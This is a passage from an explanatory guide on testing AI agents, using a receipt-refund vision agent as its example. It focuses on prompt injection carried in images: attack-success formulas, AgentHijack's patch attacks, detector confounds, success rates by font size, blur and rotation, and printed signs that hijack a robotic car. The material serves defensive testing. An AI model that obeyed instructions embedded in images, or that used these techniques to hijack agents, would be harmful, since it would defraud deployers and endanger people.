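Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition cannot yet be applied directly to AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which demands an agent will meet, or under what conditions. For a narrow agent such as the retailer's, a failure measure, an estimate of exposure and an operational design domain can supply much of what is missing. Someone who reads a supplier's claim that an agent works "up to blur σ = 2" should ask for the following:

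- **Failures:** the definition of a failure, the failure rate on clean images, and the number of refusals and unusable answers.
- **Budget:** the accepted loss as both a relative and an absolute figure, and whether the supplier chose it before testing.
- **Curve:** the result at every tested strength. If even the strongest perturbation stayed within the budget, the agent's real limit is unknown.
- **Evidence:** the number of different images, the number of runs on each, and an uncertainty interval for the limit itself.
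- **Worst cases:** the slices with the highest failure rates, their exposure, and the most harmful individual failures.
- **Measurement:** how the tester produced the condition, and how the buyer can measure the same condition in use.
- **Versions:** the exact model, prompt, tools and preprocessing that the supplier tested.

An update can invalidate a stated limit. Pettersen and Zhu tested successive versions of a detector that finds cones for an autonomous racing car. Extra training with simulated bad weather raised the detector's average first failure coefficient from 83.9% to 89.6%, but the retrained versions generally did worse than the original in snow. A buyer who saw only the average would not have known that the snow limit needed revising.

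A new resizing rule can also invalidate a limit, even if the model stays the same, because it changes the size of the text the model receives. The retailer would then have to repeat the blur tests and remeasure the relation between blur and sharpness score.

After an update, the retailer should run the same photographs through both versions and compare the results photograph by photograph. Suppose each version gives 12 wrong refunds on 600 receipts, but only four receipts fail in both. The failure rate has not changed, yet eight receipts that used to work now fail, and they may share a condition that needs a stricter limit. Rabanser and colleagues recommend building such tests into the release process, with an alert when a measure changes significantly, and Princeton University advises repeating them at regular intervals to catch gradual decline. Until the new version passes, the retailer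 can keep the old one running, or send refunds to a clerk if the supplier has withdrawn the old version.

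## Testing resistance to instructions embedded in images

A customer can write an instruction to the refund agent on a receipt, and the agent might follow it rather than treat it as information. Lighting and blur tests would not reveal this, because their receipts contain no instructions.

### Why a model may obey text in a picture

A well-written conventional program keeps commands separate from data. If a customer enters "delete all records" as a surname, the program stores those words as a name. A vision-language model has no such barrier. It receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and the photograph as one sequence of tokens and computes its response from all of them. Developers train their models to prioritize the retailer's instructions over any text in a photograph, but this learned tendency sometimes fails.

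Typographic prompt injection places text in an image so that a model follows it as an instruction. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) points out that such text may get past safety filters that check only typed text.

Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, identify two factors that decide whether these attacks work: whether the model can read the text, and whether it refuses to comply. With an agent, the surrounding software also has to carry out the action. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result, so

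attack success rate = P(reads the text) × P(obeys, if it reads) × P(action takes effect, if it obeys).

Suppose a model reads a faint handwritten instruction 10% of the time and obeys half of the instructions it reads. If every action takes effect, the attack success rate is 5%. Its successor obeys only 10% of the instructions it reads but reads 95% of them, so the rate nearly doubles to 9.5%. Testers can measure reading separately by asking the model, in another run, to copy out all the text it sees. Otherwise they may mistake a failure to read the instruction, for example in dim light, for resistance.

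### What malicious text can do

Some text misleads the model about what it is looking at. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes this to a bias towards text, which can outweigh the rest of a scene. SceneTAP, an earlier attack it describes, generated misleading words that matched their surroundings and still worked after researchers printed and rephotographed them. The equivalent on a receipt is a sticker with a false total. Checking the total against the purchase records will help, but training the agent to ignore commands won't, because the sticker doesn't contain one.

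Other tests embed requests for harmful content in the image. *Reading Between the Pixels* used 1,000 such requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o judged that the model had complied. The typed prompt told the model to follow the instructions in the image, so this setup tests whether a model refuses harmful requests but can't show whether it treats data as commands. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of disallowed requests in images separately from tests of prompt injection.

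The retailer's main concern is text that redirects an agent's actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in material that an agent processes during a task. An attack succeeds when the model follows the instruction as if the user had given it. The resulting action may look ordinary. The refund agent approves refunds all day, so if someone tricks it into approving one more, a filter for harmful content has nothing harmful to detect.

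### Operating condition or threat?

A car's specification can exclude fog because the car can stop when fog appears, and handling fog badly doesn't make fog more common. But attackers look for the inputs an agent handles worst, including those its specification excludes. If the retailer declares receipts with malicious instructions to be outside the domain, customers can still send them. The fallback would then depend on the agent recognising the instruction as malicious, so it would not be triggered when the agent obeys the instruction instead.

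Weighting by exposure fails for the same reason. If one wording in 1,000 works, wordings picked at random would succeed 0.1% of the time, but someone who finds the working one can use it every time.

These differences are a good reason to treat security as a separate property. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, does this in its *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), which rates a product one task at a time. The ladder puts "Bounded" (the agent stays within its supported tasks) at level R2, "Robust" (it handles unusual circumstances) at R3 and "Secure" (it resists attack) at R4. Security comes late because agents that are not bounded, confidential or robust typically cannot be reasonably secure. The order also saves work, since security tests often look for ways to make an agent break requirements from the lower levels.

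The same reasoning applies to the refund agent. If soft focus alone makes it overpay, a fraudster doesn't need to write anything.

But a retailer that leaves all security work until the end may discover that the agent has too many permissions only when changing them is expensive. An agent that passes the "Bounded" level would still be open to the most obvious attack, because approving refunds is one of its supported tasks. And since the agent deals with the public from its first day, it needs to be secure before launch, however robust it is. When the ladder appeared in December 2025, it could not yet be used to certify that an agent was secure. McGregor and colleagues found that no retail order-management agent did well enough on research benchmarks to justify testing even for R1, "Capable".

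A specification can instead list untrusted text as a condition inside the domain, as the refund agent's does with "extra text: present". Testers then have to test such text in combination with dim light and small print, and a supplier cannot dismiss every successful attack as outside the domain. However, the entry does not specify an attacker's skill or persistence, since it covers both a scribbled phone number and an instruction refined over 200 attempts.

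The retailer should therefore use both a domain and a separate threat model. The domain can state that the agent must work when strangers have written on the receipt, while the threat model describes what an attacker can do and which outcomes the retailer must prevent. For receipts with ordinary notes, the retailer can report average accuracy, weighted by how often the agent encounters each kind of note. It should report attack success separately, along with the number of attempts and the attackers' skill.

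Exclusions help when software enforces them. If a screen-reading agent's browser can open only three websites, text on other sites can't reach the model. Advice in the manual to avoid untrusted websites doesn't block that text. Even with the browser restricted, the developer would have to block strangers' reviews and advertisements on the three approved sites, or include them in the tests.

### Why the refund agent cannot exclude customers' text

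The refund agent's job requires it to read text that customers supply. Cropping the photograph to the receipt removes a letter lying beside it, but not words between the printed lines, and a customer with a printer can produce an entire receipt. Sending every receipt with handwriting to a clerk would be safer, but the software can't reliably find handwriting, and the retailer would lose much of the benefit of automation.

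The refund agent's own user may be an attacker, whereas most discussions of prompt injection describe a third party attacking an innocent user. McGregor and colleagues call an agent that puts the deploying organisation's interests first a "deployer agent", and their examples include online shopping agents that handle returns. OpenAI calls an attack direct when users try to override the developer's instructions, and indirect when the instructions come from third-party content. A customer's note on a receipt is direct by this definition, but it reaches the model inside an image, as third-party content often does. A supplier's results for typed direct attacks may therefore be too optimistic for the refund agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's failure rates were low when attacks came directly through chat and higher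 when they came through tools and outside content.

### Designing the attack test

A test plan should specify who controls which part of the image, what the agent may do, what the user has asked for and which outcome counts as a failure. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide most of these details for agents that operate a computer from screenshots. They placed a specially trained image, or patch, on web pages that the agents visited during harmless tasks. The table compares their plan with a possible one for the refund agent.

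| Part of the plan | Refund agent | AgentHijack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The whole photograph and the customer's message | One region of a web page, 700 by 500 pixels |
| What the attacker cannot change | The retailer's instructions, purchase records and payment software | The system prompt, user's request, model and software that carries out actions |
| Relevant permissions | Look up purchases; approve up to £25 | Open a terminal and run commands |
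| User's task | Refund a genuine purchase of £11.70 | Open a terminal and write a harmless note |
| Forbidden outcome | A payment above £11.70, or for another purchase | For example, copying a private key or stopping a service |
| Evidence | A copy of the payment records | Files and services on the test computer |

An agent's permissions affect the test result as much as the model does. All of AgentHijack's harmless tasks already required a terminal, so an attack only had to add one command. An agent without terminal access could not fail in that way.

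Testers also need to know how often the agent completes its proper task, with and without an attack. An agent that sends every receipt with writing on it to a clerk would have an attack success rate of zero but be of little use to customers who write on their receipts. Completing the task doesn't prove that the agent is safe, since in some of AgentHijack's successful attacks, the agent ran the malicious command and then carried on with the user's task. Similarly, a customer might receive the correct refund for one purchase and an improper refund for another, so the tester should check the whole payment record.

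Attack tests need isolated copies of everything the agent can change. Liu and colleagues used their own web pages, artificial files and virtual machines that they could restore. The retailer can reuse the copy of its purchase records from the blur tests.

### Scoring text, action and environment

AgentHijack measures attack success at three levels. An attack succeeds at the text level if the model's output contains the complete target command, at the action level if the software recognises the output as the intended action, and at the environment level if the forbidden change happens. The test combined 15 malicious goals, two kinds of web page and four harmless tasks, which gave 120 cases for each of five models. The table shows success rates in per cent.

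| Model | Text | Action | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| All 600 cases | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

UI-TARS produced the target command every time, but the forbidden change never happened. It would rank as the most vulnerable of the five if the test scored only its text, and as the safest if the test checked only the computer afterwards. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 complete successes, so the overall rate of 20.3% depends heavily on that one model.

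The fall from 84.5% for text to 47.0% for actions is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe the text score as an offline measure and the action score as an online one. In the online test, a browser displayed the patch on a live page, where cropping, compression and small layout changes could have weakened it. Some of the loss may therefore come from a damaged patch rather than from software rejecting the model's command. To find where the loss occurs, a tester should save the model's text, the action and the final state from the same run.

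The environment score is the best measure of harm, but the other two can reveal weaknesses that could cause harm after an update. If the refund agent tries to approve an improper £25 refund and fails only because it formats the request wrongly, a more competent model may succeed. A check in the payment software offers better protection because it works even when the model obeys the attacker.

AgentHijack's patch contains no readable instruction, so the study does not measure typographic prompt injection. Liu and colleagues trained each patch on the model it would attack, which is possible with open models but not directly with a commercial model whose weights are secret. The patch also depended on its position, working in 11 of 12 trials in its original position and in none of 96 trials in eight other positions. The retailer can use the scoring method without expecting similar rates.

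### Control images

If the refund agent pays the wrong amount when a receipt carries a malicious instruction, the cause might be that the added text covers a digit, not that the agent followed the instruction. Liu and colleagues checked for such side effects by replacing their trained patch with random patches and with harmless crops from ordinary screenshots, and neither produced the attack.

Controls need more care with text. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, examined a detector designed to recognise injected instructions before a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, acts on them. The detector uses the model's internal activity. They added a banner with a malicious instruction to one screenshot in each recorded web task. The detector achieved an AUC of 0.998, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked screenshot scores higher than a randomly chosen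 clean one (0.5 is chance). At a threshold that caught 95% of the attacks, it flagged only 0.5% of the clean screenshots.

They then kept the banner's position, font and colour and changed only its content.

| Banner | AUC against clean screenshots | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled text of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
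| Harmless command | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The detector could not tell the malicious instruction from scrambled text. It apparently responded mostly to the presence of a banner full of text, which the clean screenshots lacked. The text's meaning may still have had some effect, since the malicious banner scored higher than the one with a harmless command in 18 of 20 pairs.

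The study is small, with one main model, 20 test tasks and five harmless commands, and the 95% interval for the 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647. The scrambled text kept the malicious text's punctuation and mix of capital and lowercase letters, so the detector might have been responding to those. Li and colleagues measured whether an injection was present but not whether the model obeyed it.

A simpler version of the same problem appeared when the instructions were in a page's underlying text or a tool's output. A basic classifier using four numbers, including how much longer the prompt had become, separated attacked from clean steps perfectly because every attack made the prompt longer. The detector that read the model's internal activity scored only 0.705 and 0.771. A perfect score may therefore show only that the attacked examples differ from the clean ones in some trivial way.

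On the refund agent's receipts, this kind of detector could mistake a birthday greeting for an attack. If 10% of receipts have harmless added writing and the detector flags nine out of ten of them, 9% of all receipts go to a clerk unnecessarily. The retailer should test both the detector and the agent on several versions of each receipt, with any addition in the same place and at the same size.

| Version of the receipt | What it helps to measure |
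|---|---|
| No addition | The ordinary error rate |
| Blank sticker | The effect of covering part of the receipt |
| Scrambled letters | The effect of extra text without meaning |
| Harmless note or command | Errors and false alarms caused by legitimate writing |
| Malicious instruction | The effect of the attack, by comparison with the other versions |

If the agent overpays on 6.0% of receipts with a malicious instruction and on 5.5% of receipts with scrambled letters, the instruction probably adds little to the overpayment rate. If the rate with scrambled letters is 0.5%, the agent is probably obeying the instruction.

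### Why published success rates disagree

Published attack success rates range from 0% to 100%, largely because the studies tested different things.

| Test | What the attacker supplied | What counted as success | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Image-based Prompt Injection* | Large coloured text across a photograph | The model followed the text instead of describing the photograph | 73 to 100, for 12 wordings |
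| Wang and colleagues, image-only method | Hidden changes to an image, and nothing else | The agent did an unrelated task | 0 in every setting |
| Wang and colleagues, combined method | Hidden changes to an image, plus text in the user's command and a document | The agent did an unrelated task | 8.3 to 97.0 |
| AgentHijack | A trained patch on a web page | A forbidden change to the computer | 0 to 55.8, for five models |

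The high rates come from *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), where the injected text was easy to read, asked for something harmless, and replaced only the task of describing a photograph. The model had little reason to refuse, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent with firm instructions and a payment limit would behave.

The 0% success rate for the image-only method comes from Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*. They built one agent that suggests recipes and another that writes poems, ran each on two models, and tried to make them edit text or classify its sentiment instead. The image-only method, developed by other researchers, changes pixels slightly so that the model's internal representation of the picture carries the instruction. Wang and colleagues conclude that embedding malicious instructions in an image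 is not enough to hijack such an agent, but they tested only hidden changes, so their result doesn't show that the agents would ignore an instruction in plain handwriting.

Hidden image changes did matter when combined with text. Wang and colleagues' own attack altered the image, the user's command and an outside document together. Removing the image changes lowered its success rate by 6 to 28 percentage points in the four settings where they tested this, and replacing them with random noise did not work as well. They also tried to make a small vehicle drive past a stop sign. A plain text command worked in four of ten runs, and the full attack worked in nine. Because the full attack used both an altered sign and specially optimised text, this test does not show how much the sign contributed.

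An attacker who controls the image, the command and a document has more access than most third parties. But a customer using the refund agent controls both the photograph and the message, so the retailer should test them together. Even if no attack succeeded when each was tested separately, that would not rule out an attack that needs both.

### How many attempts to make

If testers make 50 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 6%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to ordinary failures. Fifty photographs of one wording are weaker evidence than 50 different wordings, because they show only that this wording fails.

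Low rates matter more when an attacker can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Limiting customers to three photographs per claim would reduce this to about 3% per claim, although someone who filed 33 claims would still get 99 attempts. A real attacker may succeed more often than the formula predicts by learning from each failure.

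The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. With a £25 limit, 100 attempts at a 1% success rate would cost the retailer an average of at most £25. A check against the purchase records could reduce the loss further. A screen-reading agent with access to private files needs a much lower rate, because nobody can undo a leak.

### Results from developers' system cards

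Anthropic and OpenAI both report results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark draws on attacks from red-teaming competitions, in which people try to make agents leak or destroy data, or make unauthorised payments. The attacks cover coding, computer use and other tools. The table shows the estimated probability, in per cent, that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Anthropic's report, 1,130 attacks | OpenAI's report, 1,810 attacks |
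|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 | – |
| Muse Spark | 16.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5 |

Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable, since GPT-5.6 Sol has a different score in each report. The reports used different sets of attacks, and Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on.

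The benchmark also shows that the independence formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. In Anthropic's report, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would have a 38% chance of at least one success, but the reported rate for fifteen attempts is 20.0%. A likely reason is that the 3.1% average combines scenarios that resist almost every attack with others that are easy to attack.

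Results were more favourable in OpenAI's internal tests, where Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. But OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so Gray Swan's attacks are a more independent check.

Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give false confidence, and also uses an attacker that adapts to the test scenarios. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of attacks succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every scenario had the same number of attacks, the success rate in that one was about 7.6%.

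Earlier results were much worse. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time in a screen-based system. By the 200th attempt, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, so a good result there is weak evidence of resistance in screen-based systems.

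Safeguards outside the model vary in how much they help. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. In the Opus 5 screen tests with extended thinking, detectors that inspect incoming content lowered the rate from 0.54% to 0.25%. Without extended thinking, the rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when the detectors were used.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. The article also notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the result would be consistent with attacks succeeding in about 2% of real scenarios.

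These scores do not separate instructions in images from instructions in web pages, code or other text, and none covers photographs of receipts. The retailer can use them to choose which models to try, then have testers attack its own agent running on each one, with the same number of attempts per model. After an update, it should repeat the attacks that worked and give the testers time to look for new ones.

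## How viewing conditions change whether embedded instructions work

The refund agent will receive dim, blurred and tilted photographs, and some of them may carry instructions, so the retailer has to repeat its attack tests under those conditions. The earlier formula for the attack success rate then applies separately to each condition c:

A(c) = r(c) × o(c),

where r(c) is the share of instructions the model reads and o(c) is the share of those it obeys. (This version assumes that every obeyed instruction takes effect.)

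Suppose a model reads the embedded instruction in 95% of sharp photographs and obeys 40% of the instructions it reads. The attack then succeeds in 38% of sharp photographs. If heavy blur cuts the reading rate to 5%, the success rate falls to 2%, even though the model still obeys 40% of the instructions it reads. Writing the instruction in bigger letters could bring the success rate back up.

Unreadable images also reduce the amount of evidence. Zero successes in 300 attempts would normally put the upper bound on the attack rate at about 1%. But if the model could read only 30 of the 300 instructions, only those 30 attempts test whether it obeys, and it might still obey up to about 10% of the instructions it can read.

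### Font size in Cisco's tests

The most detailed measurements come from *Reading Between the Pixels*, by researchers at Cisco. They gave four models 1,000 harmful requests as typed text, then as black sans-serif text on a white 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, in twelve font sizes. They turned off the guardrails around the three commercial models. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent for some of the font sizes.

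| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8 pixels | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10 pixels | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 12 pixels | 7.0 | 18.8 | 75.5 | 42.7 |
| 20 pixels | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 28 pixels | 5.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 46.0 |
| Typed text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

The rates climb steeply up to about 10 pixels and then level off. In their summary of the study on Cisco's blog, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues conclude that models begin to read the text reliably at around 8 to 10 pixels. The threshold is sharper for some models than for others, and Qwen3-VL had already reached half its highest rate at 6 pixels.

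Digits in a typical sans-serif font are about 0.7 times as tall as the font size, so the threshold corresponds to digits 6 or 7 pixels tall. The refund agent's domain requires the digits in the total to be at least 12 pixels tall, and the app measures only the total. An instruction in print half that height could therefore go unmeasured and still be legible to the model.

The typed requests show that a model's ability to read the text only partly explains how often it complies. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of typed requests but at most 7.7% of the same requests in images, even at sizes it could presumably read easily. Claude's rate fell by more than half, while the rates for Mistral and Qwen3-VL changed much less. Testers therefore can't assume that a model will obey instructions in an image as often as it obeys the same instructions when typed.

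Averages over many wordings also hide how often the strongest attacks succeed. About an eighth of the requests came from TAP, an automated method that rewrites a request until a model complies. In 20-pixel images, TAP requests succeeded against GPT-4o 38.4% of the time, while ordinary jailbreak prompts succeeded 2.2% of the time. TAP requests produced nearly two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures.

Cisco measured compliance with harmful requests, not the hijacking of an agent during another task. Its reading threshold is therefore more likely than its compliance rates to apply to the refund agent.

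### Blur, rotation and contrast

The researchers also altered the 20-pixel images. They reran the unaltered images for this comparison, so the first row differs from the 20-pixel row above.

| Change to the image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| Grey background | 8.1 | 17.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |
| Half the contrast | 7.6 | 14.9 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
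| Gaussian noise | 5.1 | 16.6 | 74.4 | 41.8 |
| Moderate blur (σ = 2) | 5.5 | 14.9 | 73.5 | 38.3 |
| Heavy blur (σ = 5) | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |
| Blur, noise and low contrast | 3.0 | 3.2 | 44.6 | 28.7 |
| Rotation by 30° | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| Rotation by 90° | 4.8 | 9.2 | 39.9 | 18.2 |

Heavy blur reduced the attack success rate against Claude to 0.7%, from 16.4% in the font-size test or 18.0% in the second run. Digits in a 20-pixel font are only about 14 pixels tall, and a blur of σ = 5 makes them unreadable, as it would the total on a receipt, so the low rate doesn't show that Claude resisted the instructions. The study did not test whether the models could still do useful work with the blurred images, so it doesn't show whether any level of blur stops attacks and leaves the task intact.

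For an agent that reads text, such a level is unlikely to help. A customer can write an instruction as large and dark as the printed total, so any photograph in which the agent can read the total can also carry a legible instruction. Deliberately blurring every upload would mainly make the agent misread more receipts.

Turning the image by 30° roughly halved the rates at which embedded instructions worked on Claude and Mistral, cut Qwen3-VL's rate by 43%, and made no difference to GPT-4o's. (The paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation, which its figures contradict.) Cropped corners probably don't explain the drop, because turning a square image by 90° crops nothing, yet the rates fell about as much. This gives the retailer little protection, since a customer can write at an angle and hold the phone so that the instruction appears upright in the image.

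Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Qwen3-VL's rate for unaltered 20-pixel text was 48.2% in one run and 43.4% in the other, so GPT-4o's rise of about two points on a grey background is weak evidence that the background mattered.

### Unreadable or refused

Balakrishnan and Mendapara looked at why attacks embedded in damaged images failed. For each kind of damage, they selected 50 requests that GPT-4o and Claude had both followed as typed text but neither had followed in the damaged image. They sorted the failures into refusals, reports that the text was unreadable, and other responses such as misreadings.

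Attacks on GPT-4o had a success rate of zero with both 6-pixel text and text rotated by 90°. With 6-pixel text, 35 of the 50 failures were reading failures and 10 were refusals. With rotated text, 12 were reading failures and 28 were refusals, so only the rotated-text test gives much evidence that GPT-4o would refuse a legible request.

They next made small changes to the pixels that helped the models recover the text. GPT-4o's reading failures at 6 pixels fell from 35 to 10, its refusals rose from 10 to 28, and one attack succeeded. Claude's empty responses to the 50 heavily blurred images fell from 39 to 14, and 14 attacks succeeded. Both models had scored zero before the changes, but Claude complied much more often than GPT-4o afterward.

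These counts don't perfectly separate reading from obeying, because an empty response might be a silent refusal and the pixel changes may have affected obedience directly. On the images turned by 90°, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19, and empty responses fell by a smaller amount. The 50 requests were chosen deliberately, so the counts don't estimate rates for other text.

A filter that extracts text from the image and looks for commands may not solve the problem. According to the second post in Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels* series, conventional text recognition struggles with tiny or heavily blurred text that a model can still read in an altered image. The retailer should therefore also test any such filter on poor-quality images.

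### Embedding distance as a warning signal

Cisco's researchers looked for a cheap way to predict whether a model will read an image as its intended text. They used a multimodal embedding model, which turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers (a vector), with similar content producing similar vectors. For a request p and an image I of it, they scaled both vectors to length 1 and measured the distance between them:

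d(p, I) = ‖ v(I)/‖v(I)‖ − v(p)/‖v(p)‖ ‖

Here v(I) and v(p) are the vectors for the image and the text. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. With the JinaCLIP embedding model, the average distance fell from 1.265 for 6-pixel text to 1.090 for 28-pixel text.

Across the twelve font sizes, attacks succeeded more often when the embedding distance was smaller. The correlations ranged from −0.71 to −0.93 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship) across two embedding models and four target models. The researchers suggest using this distance to flag risky images before they reach the model.

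These correlations compare averages for each condition, not individual images, and they depend heavily on the smallest sizes. For Claude with JinaCLIP, the published correlation is −0.73. Recalculated using only the published averages for the ten sizes from 10 pixels upwards, it is about +0.8, largely because Claude's rate happened to peak at 10 pixels. The distance seems to distinguish illegible text from legible text, but it is much less useful for predicting which legible instructions will work.

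The formula also needs the text of the attack. A tester who wrote the instruction has it, but the retailer doesn't know what a customer has written and could only compare a photograph with a list of known attacks, which a new wording might not resemble. The distance is therefore more useful to the retailer for planning tests, such as choosing the blur levels at which legibility changes most.

### Size, opacity and position

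In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested an attack closer to hijacking. They asked models about the category, colour, number or size of objects in 2,000 photographs. Each photograph contained a printed instruction to answer with a particular word, such as "sorry". An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer matched that word exactly.

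The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the twelve open models. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among four positions in the picture.

| Model | 8-point text | 12-point text | 20-point text | 20-point text at 25% opacity | Range over positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.3 | 78.5 | 90.5 | 49.0 | 82.3 to 90.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-72B | 2.0 | 41.5 | 68.8 | 24.7 | 35.0 to 68.8 |
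| Ovis2-34B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 14.3 | 4.2 | 14.3 to 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

Larger and darker text generally worked better, but the best position depended on the model. Cheng and colleagues used one position for most of their experiments because it was often the most effective. That position was the least effective of the four for Ovis2-34B, so the 14.3% success rate there understates the model's vulnerability by more than half.

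To measure reading separately, they asked the models to output only the instruction in the image. The smaller models often copied it correctly, but hardly ever followed it when asked about the photograph. Their attack rate was therefore low because they didn't obey instructions they could often read. This may not reflect good judgement, though. A small model may just be bad at following conditional instructions, and a more capable replacement could lose the protection this happens to provide.

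Most models could also copy out text at 25% opacity, as well as near-black text on black and near-white text on white. Faint text may therefore lower obedience as well as reading, so o(c) is not always constant. Checking that people can read the image makes sense for ordinary accuracy tests, but testers should not discard an attack image for failing that check, because the model may easily read text that a person overlooks.

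Instructions hidden by slight differences in brightness matter most in screenshots and uploaded files, which preserve exact pixel values. A difference of 5 brightness levels out of 255 would probably disappear in the noise of a phone photograph of printed paper. The retailer takes photographs through its own app, so its agent avoids some hidden attacks that an agent reading email attachments would face.

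GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, answered "sorry" as instructed in 60.0% and 66.5% of tests. When Cheng and colleagues added a typed instruction to ignore text in the image, the rates fell to 12.0% and 50.0%. The refund agent cannot use this defence, because a receipt consists almost entirely of text.

### Signs in front of a robotic car

Physical tests add print quality, camera noise and changing light as variables. For *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) built a small robotic car that sent camera images to a model and received driving commands back. They parked another robot in its way, so the correct command was to stop. They then put a printed sign on that robot or beside the route and counted how often the model told the car to proceed. The table gives the results in per cent.

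| Sign | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 17.4 |
| On the robot ahead | 87.8 | 54.3 |
| Beside the route | 92.5 | 42.1 |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly identified that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but still instructed the car to proceed because of the text on the sign.

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports that the attacks worked in photographs taken in both good and poor light, but it combines all lighting conditions into one rate for each sign position. With the sign on the robot, GPT-4o's average rate was 87.8%. If half of those photographs were dim, the rate in dim light was at least 76%. If only a fifth were dim, it could have been as low as 39%. Testers should record each photograph's light level and report a separate rate for each level.

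In the comparison without a sign, the object that carried the sign was also missing. Testing a blank sign and one with harmless text, as in the refund agent's control images, would have shown how much of the effect came from the words.

A sign's appearance affected how often it misled the model, even when the words were easy to read. In a simulated drone-landing task, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours misled GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, and optimising the colours as well raised this to 72.8%. Tests that use only black letters on white paper can therefore greatly underestimate how often these attacks succeed.

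Poor viewing conditions don't always weaken an attack. Burbano and colleagues added simulated rain to images that already contained a sign. In a vehicle-tracking task, the attack success rate fell from 91.0% to 80.1% for GPT-4o but rose from 66.5% to 76.5% for InternVL. InternVL's rate also rose in the landing task, from 52.2% to 62.5%. Rain may hide the rest of the scene more than it hides large lettering. The increases could also be chance, since the intervals around the dry-weather rates are about ten points either way. They might also reflect ordinary mistakes. We can't tell, because the paper gives no error rates for rainy images without a sign.

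Attackers can also design their signs for bad conditions. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* reports success rates above 80% on a ground vehicle despite changes in distance, text rotation, lighting and motion blur, using prompts selected in advance for how reliably models recognise them. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked models with photographs taken through smart glasses in more than 200 places. Their highest success rate was 60% in real-world settings, compared with 96% in simulated ones.

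Distance matters mainly because it changes how large the letters appear in the image. A letter that is 40 pixels tall from one metre away is about 10 pixels tall from four metres. An attacker who expects the camera to be four metres away can print the letters four times as large, so testing one size of sign at several distances measures that sign's range but is weak evidence of the model's resistance.

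### Instructions that appear after resizing

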